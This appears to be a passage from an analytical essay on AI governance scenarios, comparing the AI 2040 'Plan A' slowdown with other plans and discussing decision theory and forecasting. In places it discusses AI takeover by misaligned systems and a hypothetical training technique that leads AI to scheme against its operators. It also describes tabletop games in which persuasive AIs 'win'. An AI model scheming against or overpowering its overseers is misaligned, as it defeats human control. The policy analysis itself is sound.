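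3. Training resumes in 2030, but developers have to make almost all their research public. Regulators steer them towards larger data centres and away from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot take back a leaked algorithm.
4. AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035. Developers then stop making it more capable while researchers use it to work on alignment.
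5. In 2040, regulators allow a careful move to superintelligence.

China also builds in Canada and America builds in Mongolia, so that each country would lose its new data centres if the deal collapsed. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the advice as "slow everything down", which is accurate only compared with the alternative. In the scenario, the world's real output still rises by about 50 percent in 2032 alone.

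Alexander gives three reasons for not going more slowly. First, arms control agreements tend to break down. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and the last American–Russian START treaty expired in 2026. Second, a country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might gain a decisive advantage after a little more than a decade. Third, as chips and algorithms improve, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

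### Plans A to S

*AI 2040* also describes what happens if the United States chooses differently at the 2029 branch point. Hamamoto reports estimates for most of these plans from a supplement by Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2040*. Lifland assumes that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029, and says he is very unsure of the exact figures. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors.

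| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a slowdown with China that both can verify | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra time on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own developers through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
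| C | Leaves it to the leading laboratory to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Lets developers race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks an indefinite worldwide halt | No estimate | No estimate | Included in "other" |

The comparison is fairer than many between published scenarios, because the plans start from the same world. In both Plan A and Plan C, China wants to verify any agreement for itself. The deal fails in Plan C because the United States decides not to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

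*AI 2040* compares several plans under little more than one set of external conditions, whereas the British scenarios cover five sets of conditions under a single policy. Every plan in *AI 2040* unfolds in a world where AI could automate its own development around 2030, and Plan A gets much more attention than the others. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the person who wrote the shorter scenarios says that he went into less detail and let them end ambiguously. *AI 2040* refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027* for what follows a race.

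The authors' disagreements provide a rough test of other columns. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 10 percent (Daniel Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D, but only from 70 to 81 percent under Plan A. Both men give Plan A better odds, but its advantage is at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo and at most 26 for Greenblatt, so Greenblatt would have to give the slowdown's downsides more weight in deciding whether it was worthwhile.

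### Where the letters came from

Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had used the same lettering in 2025 for plans to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He matched each plan to a level of political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to give up for safety.

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work.
- Plan B relies on the US government to secure a lead of one to three years.
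- Plan C uses the two to nine months by which the leading company is ahead.
- Plan D is for a small team inside a company that gives it little support and limited computing power.
- Plan E covers the case where almost nobody is making an effort, so the priority is to increase political will.

He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. That difference reflects both the plan and the political conditions, so it doesn't measure how much a safety team would reduce the risk by switching plans.

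In the 2025 version, the letters stand mainly for external conditions. A safety researcher cannot choose how much the government cares, so she finds out how much support she has and follows the matching plan. In *AI 2040*, the letters stand for what the United States decides to do. Plan D changed most, from sensible advice for a team with little support to a national race that *AI 2040* calls "atrocious". A laboratory employee and a president discussing "Plan D" could easily be talking about different things, because the employee would be asking how to cope with a race and the president whether to allow it.

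### Scenario scrutiny in practice

The AI Futures Project tested Plan A with scenario scrutiny, its method of narrating how a policy could succeed. Its 2025 essay on the method gives an example from its work on the scenario that followed *AI 2027*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI better than the best human programmers. It then realised that the two countries would struggle to verify the pause, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The team revised the scenario to include a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its own policy priorities to match.

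The method revealed a missing step here, but that is weak evidence that Plan A would work, because a writer who finds a problem can also write a solution into the scenario.

One reader of the announcement criticised the plan by writing a scenario in which an Indian company publishes a new training technique. The company leaves out important details, but developers elsewhere copy the technique within weeks. The American regulator has 200 staff and is dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time tests suggest that the technique may encourage AI to scheme against its operators, stopping it would require a confrontation between heads of government. The reader concluded that regulators could slow the improvement of algorithms by about half at most, and would do better to control chips and factories.

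This story is also invented, and its author chose what would go wrong. But it keeps the basic policy while making the regulators slower and more distracted, a kind of variation that a single success story leaves out. *AI 2040* considers some setbacks, including Chinese cheating and regulators who approve flawed safety arguments. Greenblatt also argues that a partial or badly executed version would still be useful, because verification and openness would provide much of the benefit. A version of the scenario in which half the inspections fail could test his claim.

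### What the word "recommendation" covers

*AI 2027* had to explain that its slowdown ending was not a plan. *AI 2040: Plan A* is openly a normative scenario, and its title identifies the policy its authors prefer.

Hamamoto explains that the authors recommend carrying out Plan A and that the effects shown in the story are their predictions. Alexander says they had America make only good choices and every other country behave believably, which includes trying to obstruct America when it has a reason to. The president's offer is therefore a recommendation, while China's acceptance is a prediction. If China would actually refuse, the prediction is wrong, and the recommendation may be wrong too.

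Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) includes an objection from Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts. Ngo finds it hard to tell which parts of the scenario are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that sorts them, but readers of the main story have to look it up separately.

Several of the predictions are open to dispute. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they were put there because the United States could easily overpower Canada. Another critic doubts that China would sign a deal that made American superiority permanent. The scenario gives the United States 35 percent of the world's computing power and robots and China 20 percent. Public research would give the two countries equally good algorithms, but the split is still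 some way from the tie that Alexander thinks would attract China.

The rule also treats America as a single decision-maker for more than a decade. A president elected in 2028 has to leave office by January 2037, so a successor must maintain the pause that began in 2035. Congress, the courts and the voters also have to keep cooperating. The RAND study that introduced XLRM put future decision-makers among the external uncertainties, and a president considering Plan A in 2029 would have to do the same. Alexander attributes the years of good American decisions to trustworthy AI forecasters who will advise politicians and voters. If the forecasters were less reliable, or people ignored them, the country might abandon the plan when it needed to be patient.

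A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks about a missing option, in which the US government takes over the AI companies, and doubts that a government convinced of the danger of superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Plan B merges the main American laboratories into a project under the president's control, but combines this with a campaign against China. None of the main plans shows what would happen if the United States nationalised its laboratories and also made a deal with China.

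### Why not use the same political will for a halt?

Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a policy test "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". This is too strict if it means that nobody may assume adoption, since an analyst who tests a carbon tax assumes that a government has passed it. The objection is stronger when applied to the years after adoption. Plan A works only if governments continue to support it until about 2040, so the test should also examine whether that support would last.

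If AI 2040: Plan A can assume so much political will, it also has to explain why governments should not use that political will for Plan S. In Plan S, a president persuades China and most of the world to stop frontier development indefinitely. Existing models stay in use, but governments ban research into better algorithms.

The authors mainly reply that a complete halt would not last. According to Hamamoto, they think even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". Alignment researchers would have had less advanced AI to work with in the meantime, so the race would restart with less progress on safety. The authors are still sympathetic to Plan S and say it might be better than Plan A. They also consider its simplicity an advantage, since regulators with little expertise would find it harder to get wrong.

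One critic on the announcement page tries to answer the main objection to Plan S by suggesting that governments could destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories need. The critic estimates that if the deal then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would give them time to agree on another halt.

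One *AI 2040* author replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better. He worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would give its owner little advantage in Plan A but perhaps a large one in a world that had destroyed most of its chips. The critic thought that spies would probably discover such a project, that other countries would bomb it, and that its chips would mostly wear out after about five years. Neither side has direct evidence about how a ban on this scale would work.

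Nate Soares of MIRI has a different reason for preferring Plan S. He expects people who use AI to work on alignment to reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. Kokotajlo is more hopeful, and says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that alignment is probably solvable with enough time. Soares still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

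The authors conclude that the choice between Plans A and S depends on how long a deal would last and how hard alignment is. Crossing these two uncertainties gives four situations in which to compare the plans.

| | Ten years of research is enough to solve alignment | Alignment takes much longer |
|---|---|---|
| The deal collapses within ten years | Plan A has produced more safety research, but the race restarts with far more capable AI | Neither plan has solved the problem, and Plan S leaves the world further from superintelligence |
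| The deal lasts for decades | Both can succeed, and Plan A brings the benefits sooner | Plan S provides the time, while Plan A works only if regulators extend the 2035 pause |

Plan A is clearly better only in the lower left situation, the one *AI 2040* describes. In the upper left, much depends on whether mutually assured compute destruction removes the most dangerous data centres when the deal fails.

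Political will may also differ between the plans, because people would have to accept different things under each. Under Plan A, Americans would have to admit Chinese inspectors and build data centres in Mongolia, but they would receive a citizen's dividend from the profits of AI. Under Plan S, they would have to give up most of those profits. A country might therefore accept Plan A and reject Plan S, or do the opposite if voters wanted AI stopped and distrusted a complicated arrangement with China. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?* argues that recent political momentum already points more towards a halt.

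### If AI progress stalls

Every plan in *AI 2040* assumes that superintelligence is possible soon. Alexander accepts that if AI leads only to modest innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". Mowshowitz takes Plan A seriously but thinks it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

The effect of a stall in AI progress would depend heavily on its timing. In the story, governments act after AI agents have joined the workforce and AI has become the biggest election issue. If progress stopped in 2027, there would probably be no such alarm and nobody would adopt the plan. A stall soon after 2029 would waste the most effort, because the world would have suspended training for a year and set up an inspection system to slow something that was slowing anyway. Rules that make companies publish their research might also discourage them from investing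 in it.

A stall would also weaken the plan's political support. The citizen's dividend starts at $45,000 a year for each American adult in 2032 and depends on fees from a rapidly growing number of chips and robots. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50 percent growth in one year. Mowshowitz replies that slower growth would not change the central recommendation. That is reasonable if the plan's only purpose is to prevent a takeover, but voters who had accepted the restrictions in return for a large dividend might want them lifted.

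Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would oppose such a plan if he were confident that AI was an ordinary technology, and would be closer to supporting it if he expected superintelligence by 2030. Because he doesn't know which is right, he proposes that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them more willing to consider a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they do not expect the signs to appear. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since developers have already passed several points that people once treated as red lines. The warning might also come too late, because AI could become dangerous before unemployment rises that far.

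### Recommending an unlikely plan

The authors put the chance that Plan A happens at between 3 and 15 percent. Friedman adds that their own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply that the chance of the United States adopting Plan A and keeping it in good order for ten years is between about 2 and 8 percent:

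0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 2 percent

0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 8 percent

Kokotajlo answers that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. Lifland's estimates give this some support. If a campaign made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, the chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 0.01 × (72 − 25) = 0.47 percentage points. That would be a large effect for a campaign, though the same effort might achieve more if it went into a plan that governments were more willing to adopt.

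The AI Futures Project has since moved in that direction. Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 the project suggested the United States might start with domestic regulation and seek an international agreement afterwards. Its options included a temporary pause on improving frontier models and a rule that companies use perhaps 25 percent of their computing power for safety work that outsiders can examine. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that the leading laboratories use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10 percent would slow the race significantly.

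None of these measures requires China's consent. If the United States only regulated its own developers, it would be following something like Plan C+. By Lifland's figures, its chance of avoiding a takeover would then be 45 percent, compared with 25 percent for racing and 72 percent for Plan A.

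## Forecasting decisions: rivals' choices and one's own

If the United States slowed its AI developers before securing a treaty, China might do the same or try to overtake it. China's choice is external to the American government, but it may depend on what that government does first. That makes the choice harder to include in a set of scenarios than the difficulty of alignment, which doesn't depend on anyone's decisions.

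### A rival that may respond

In an invented example, a government and its rival each choose whether to pause AI development or race. The table shows how good each result is for the government, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government pauses | 80 | 20 |
| Government races | 60 | 30 |

Suppose that the rival has a 0.3 chance of pausing whatever the government does. Racing then has a slightly higher expected value:

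Pause: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38

Race: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39

Now suppose that the rival waits to see what the government does. Its chance of pausing is 0.5 if the government pauses and 0.1 if the government races:

Pause: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50

Race: 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 30 = 33

Pausing is now clearly the better choice, although the values in the table haven't changed. The overall forecast may not have changed either. An outside analyst who thought the government equally likely to pause or race would average the two probabilities, 0.5 and 0.1, and report a 0.3 chance that the rival pauses. That forecast is sound, but a government that used it to evaluate both options would race when it should pause.

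A scenario set with a single axis from "race" to "cooperation" shows only the results worth 30 and 80. Cooperation looks 50 points better, but no government can choose it alone. The government can choose to pause, which is worth 17 points more than racing if the rival responds and 1 point less if it doesn't. The axis also leaves out the result that opponents of a unilateral pause fear most, in which the rival races ahead.

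Planners could instead treat the way the rival responds as the external uncertainty. The worked example of a pause used the same fix, with each state covering what would happen under either choice.

| Kind of rival | Value of pausing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses whatever the government does | 80 | 60 |
| Races whatever the government does | 20 | 30 |
| Copies the government | 80 | 30 |
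| Does the opposite | 20 | 60 |

The government cannot choose its rival, so each row can be a scenario in which to test both options. If the rows have chances of 10, 50, 40 and 0 percent, from top to bottom, pausing again beats racing by 50 to 33. A rival might also do the opposite of what the government does, racing when it sees a chance to lead and giving up when it is far behind. If such a rival were as likely as one that copies, at 20 percent each, racing would win by 39 to 38.

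The case for pausing here therefore depends on evidence that the rival responds. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of pausing when the government races, a pause by the government is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above about 22 percent. Two developers stopping training in the same month is not good evidence of a response, since one accident may have alarmed both. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, but each was dealing with its own incidents. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators looks more like a response, though it is a much smaller concession than a pause.

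### Can a decider forecast her own decision?

A 30 percent probability that the government will pause does not help the government itself decide whether to pause. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn go further. Under Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction," they argue that people who are deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to their options at all.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz reconstructs their arguments, several of which concern betting. Decision theorists often measure beliefs by bets. For example, someone who thinks 30 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains assigns rain a probability of 0.3.

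Spohn objects that this fails when people bet on their own acts. Suppose a minister prefers racing, but would pause for a profit of more than 4. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if she pauses gives her a profit of 5, so she buys it and pauses. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but its profit of 2 is too small to change her mind. Her bets therefore show how strongly she prefers racing, not how likely she thinks she is to pause.

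Levi considers someone who already prefers one option. A minister who prefers pausing to racing, for example, would pay up to the full prize for a ticket that pays out if she pauses, because she can then pause and get her money back. Her bets imply that she is certain she will pause. But Levi thinks an act is no longer an option for someone who is certain she will not do it. Racing would then not be an option for her, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this by refusing to assign probabilities to her options.

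Spohn also argues, more simply, that people choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so its probability is of no use in the decision.

Rabinowicz replies that the betting arguments show a fault in the measuring method and do not prove that the minister has no probability. She may refuse the ticket if she doubts that she will go through with the pause. He compares her to a driver behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that the minister chooses the ticket and the pause together, so the doubt cannot arise. He accepts that she could have probabilities for her options without contradicting herself, but considers them useless for deciding.

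Rabinowicz thinks forecasts of one's own choices have some use. They can help a decision-maker choose which options to study, since there is little point in studying an unattractive option that she will almost certainly reject. This is sensible advice for small decisions, but riskier for a government. If officials don't prepare for a pause because they think ministers are unlikely to order one, ministers may be unable to order one when they want to.

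James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), argues that people need beliefs about their own acts to understand themselves as free agents. As the minister comes to see pausing as better, she becomes more confident that she will pause, and that confidence helps cause her to pause. Joyce still rejects the reasoning "I am likely to pause, so I should". He also thinks that, while deciding, she is entitled to ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

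Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), also rejects the ban. He finds it odd that onlookers may assign a probability to someone's choice when the person choosing, who usually has better evidence, may not. The ban also rules out probabilities for other events that depend on the choice. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, where his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either.

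In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are common. An airport arrivals board with mechanical flaps shows no arrival time while the flaps are turning, and a detective thinking through new evidence is between her old opinion and her next one. Liu and Price regard deciding as a similar kind of updating.

The government and its rival have the same problem as Hájek and his wife. Rabinowicz points out that if an event depends on someone's act, a probability for the event implies one for the act. The figures from the responsive rival give:

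Chance that the government pauses = (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5

A minister who accepts the 0.3 forecast of her rival's pause therefore also accepts a 50 percent forecast of her own. She can avoid this by using the two conditional probabilities, 0.5 and 0.1, separately. Levi and Spohn allow such probabilities, and she needs no others to compare her options.

Whether Joyce or Levi is right makes little difference to scenario planning, because both would tell the minister not to count the probability that she will pause as a reason for or against pausing. Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that the two disagree mainly about which states of mind to call beliefs.

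### The same act seen from outside

An outside forecaster can forecast the minister's decision like any other event. The *AI 2040* team could give odds for Plan A because none of them was the president who would have to propose it. In *AI 2027*, a member of the Oversight Committee could forecast the other nine votes from what her colleagues had said, but she would still have to decide her own.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes the two with a thought experiment. Neuroscientists put a chip that controls thoughts in the brain of a volunteer in a psychology study, and tell him they plan to send him for a walk at lunchtime. He predicts that he will go, but he has not decided to. A decision also gives people a view of their future, but that view is based on their reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely.

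Levi and Joyce both limit their claims to the choice someone is making now, so a minister can still forecast her own later decisions. If she expects to give in to pressure and lift a pause after a year, she has a reason to design one that is harder to lift, but the forecast would be a poor excuse for giving in when the time came.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Forecasters can also help a government by estimating what would happen if it adopted a policy and what would happen if it did not, without predicting which it will choose. For example, a forecasting website could ask how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2035 if the United States orders a pause by 2028, and cancel the question if no pause is ordered by then.

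But a government's reasons for adopting a policy may also affect the outcome. In the next table, which uses invented figures, a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe whether or not there has been a serious accident.

| | Chance of this situation | Chance that the government pauses | Risk of catastrophe if it pauses | Risk if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 20% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
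| No serious accident | 80% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The government pauses in 200 of 1,000 such futures, and 160 of those pauses follow an accident. Catastrophe happens in 50 of the 200, or 25 percent. The government continues in the other 800, of which 40 follow an accident, and catastrophe happens in 96 of them, or 12 percent. Accurate forecasters would therefore report that the risk is about twice as high if the government pauses. Yet the risk would be 10 percent if the government paused in all 1,000 futures and 18 percent if it never paused.

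The forecasters in this example are right to treat a pause as a sign of danger. But a minister who reads their figures as the effect of pausing would make the wrong choice. More generally, the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes in a passage that Liu and Price quote, "actions change the probabilities that acts normally obey".

Asking a separate question for each situation would fix this example, because the minister knows whether an accident has happened. It would help less if her reasons were secret, because forecasters who expected her to pause only after an alarming intelligence report would still treat a pause as bad news. The question could instead be about a pause that happened for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a court ruling on a technicality. The answer would better reflect the effect of the pause itself, though a pause imposed by a court might work less well than one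 the government supported.

Another difficulty is that a question about the results of an unlikely policy will probably be cancelled because the policy is not adopted. Given the odds for Plan A in *AI 2040*, the organisers would have to cancel a question about the plan's results at least 85 percent of the time. Forecasters would have little incentive to work hard on it, and readers would rarely find out who had been right.

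### Role-play exercises

In a role-play exercise, people make the decisions instead of forecasting them. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game typically has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A session takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version. The game's creators also made an online version, but they find in-person sessions more instructive.

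In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on 43 games over four years. They report that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, though these were not always robust. A "race or cooperation" axis could not represent an agreement that two countries sign and then break.

These findings come from the people who ran the games, and they are not 43 independent observations of how governments behave. The games share rules and assumptions about how AI develops, and players face no real consequences for starting a war. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that RAND researchers have run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. Running that many could give many officials practice, but it does not remove these problems or make the results a reliable forecast.

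The AI Futures Project's tabletop game is also relevant to how rivals respond. One player took part in two sessions with different starting conditions. In the first, an unusually capable US administration that feared an AI takeover led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the capable one that feared a takeover, and the AIs won easily.

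The player's explanation was that the two countries had different alternatives to a deal. China accepted the American offer because it would otherwise probably lose the race. When China wanted the pause, it had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and unconcerned about the risk, and China could not even persuade Brazil to support its proposal. If this explanation is right, the chance that a rival matches a pause depends heavily on which country pauses first.

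But these were only two sessions, and Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively in the second. That session began about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. The AIs in the game were also very persuasive, perhaps more so than real ones would be. Players of this game have found that the results depend partly on the person running it, who has to decide on the spot whether an unexpected plan succeeds.

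Role-play is probably better at revealing options than at estimating probabilities. An official who plays the rival may notice a reason to refuse a deal, one that her own department had missed. When she plays her own government, she practises a decision she may have to make. Organisers who then reported that "60 percent of players paused" would be treating that practice as a forecast, for which it is weak evidence.

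### Forecasts that change the decision

A forecast of a decision can reach the people making it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as, roughly, a prediction that makes itself true. For example, when a credit-scoring system labels someone a bad risk, lenders charge her more, which makes her more likely to default.

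The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes about the power of predictions in her 2026 book *Prophecy*. *When AI Forecasts Become Self-Fulfilling (and Who This Hurts)*, an interview with her on the AI-Curious podcast, covers AI systems in hiring, lending and insurance whose predictions can shape people's lives rather than just measure them. It also discusses why predictions about people are more ethically difficult than predictions about the weather, which doesn't change in response to a forecast.

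In the best-known experiment, at an American elementary school in the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the children an intelligence test and told teachers that it predicted which children were about to "bloom". In fact, they had chosen these children at random, about 20 percent of the total. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. King and Mertens also cite a later review of such research that warns against overstating the size of the effect.

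The example of two governments shows how a forecast could start a race. Suppose the rival values the four results in the same way from its own side, and both governments must choose at the same time. Each does better by racing if the other's chance of pausing is below one in three, and by pausing if it is above. Both therefore race if they trust a forecast that puts this chance at 20 percent, and pause if they trust one that puts it at 50 percent.

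Either forecast would seem to have been right, and neither government would find out that the other forecast could have been right too. King and Mertens make this criticism of self-fulfilling prophecies in general, arguing that because the prediction turns out true, nothing alerts people to the mistake behind it. This problem is also the strongest reason to take seriously Saffron Huang's worry that *AI 2027* makes a race seem inevitable.

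Still, this can happen only if both governments trust the same forecast and have no better information about each other. Real governments have diplomats and spies, and they can talk to each other before choosing. The cases from lending and schools also involve someone with power over the person in the prediction, such as a bank that can raise a borrower's interest rate. A group that publishes a scenario cannot make a president enter a race. These cases show that predictions can change behaviour, but they are weak evidence that AI scenarios change what governments do.

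A forecast can also make itself false. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a person who sees a prediction of what he will do and sets out to defy it. No prediction shown to him could be right, even if the forecaster knew everything about him. Similarly, a government alarmed by a forecast of a race might open negotiations, and the forecast would then look wrong because the government had heeded it as a warning.

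Forecasters could reduce both problems by stating what they assumed about their readers when they arrived at their figure. In the example, they could publish one forecast that both governments will race if each expects the other to race, and another that both will pause if each expects the other to pause. The governments would then know that they needed to change each other's expectations, which they could not learn from a single figure of 20 percent.
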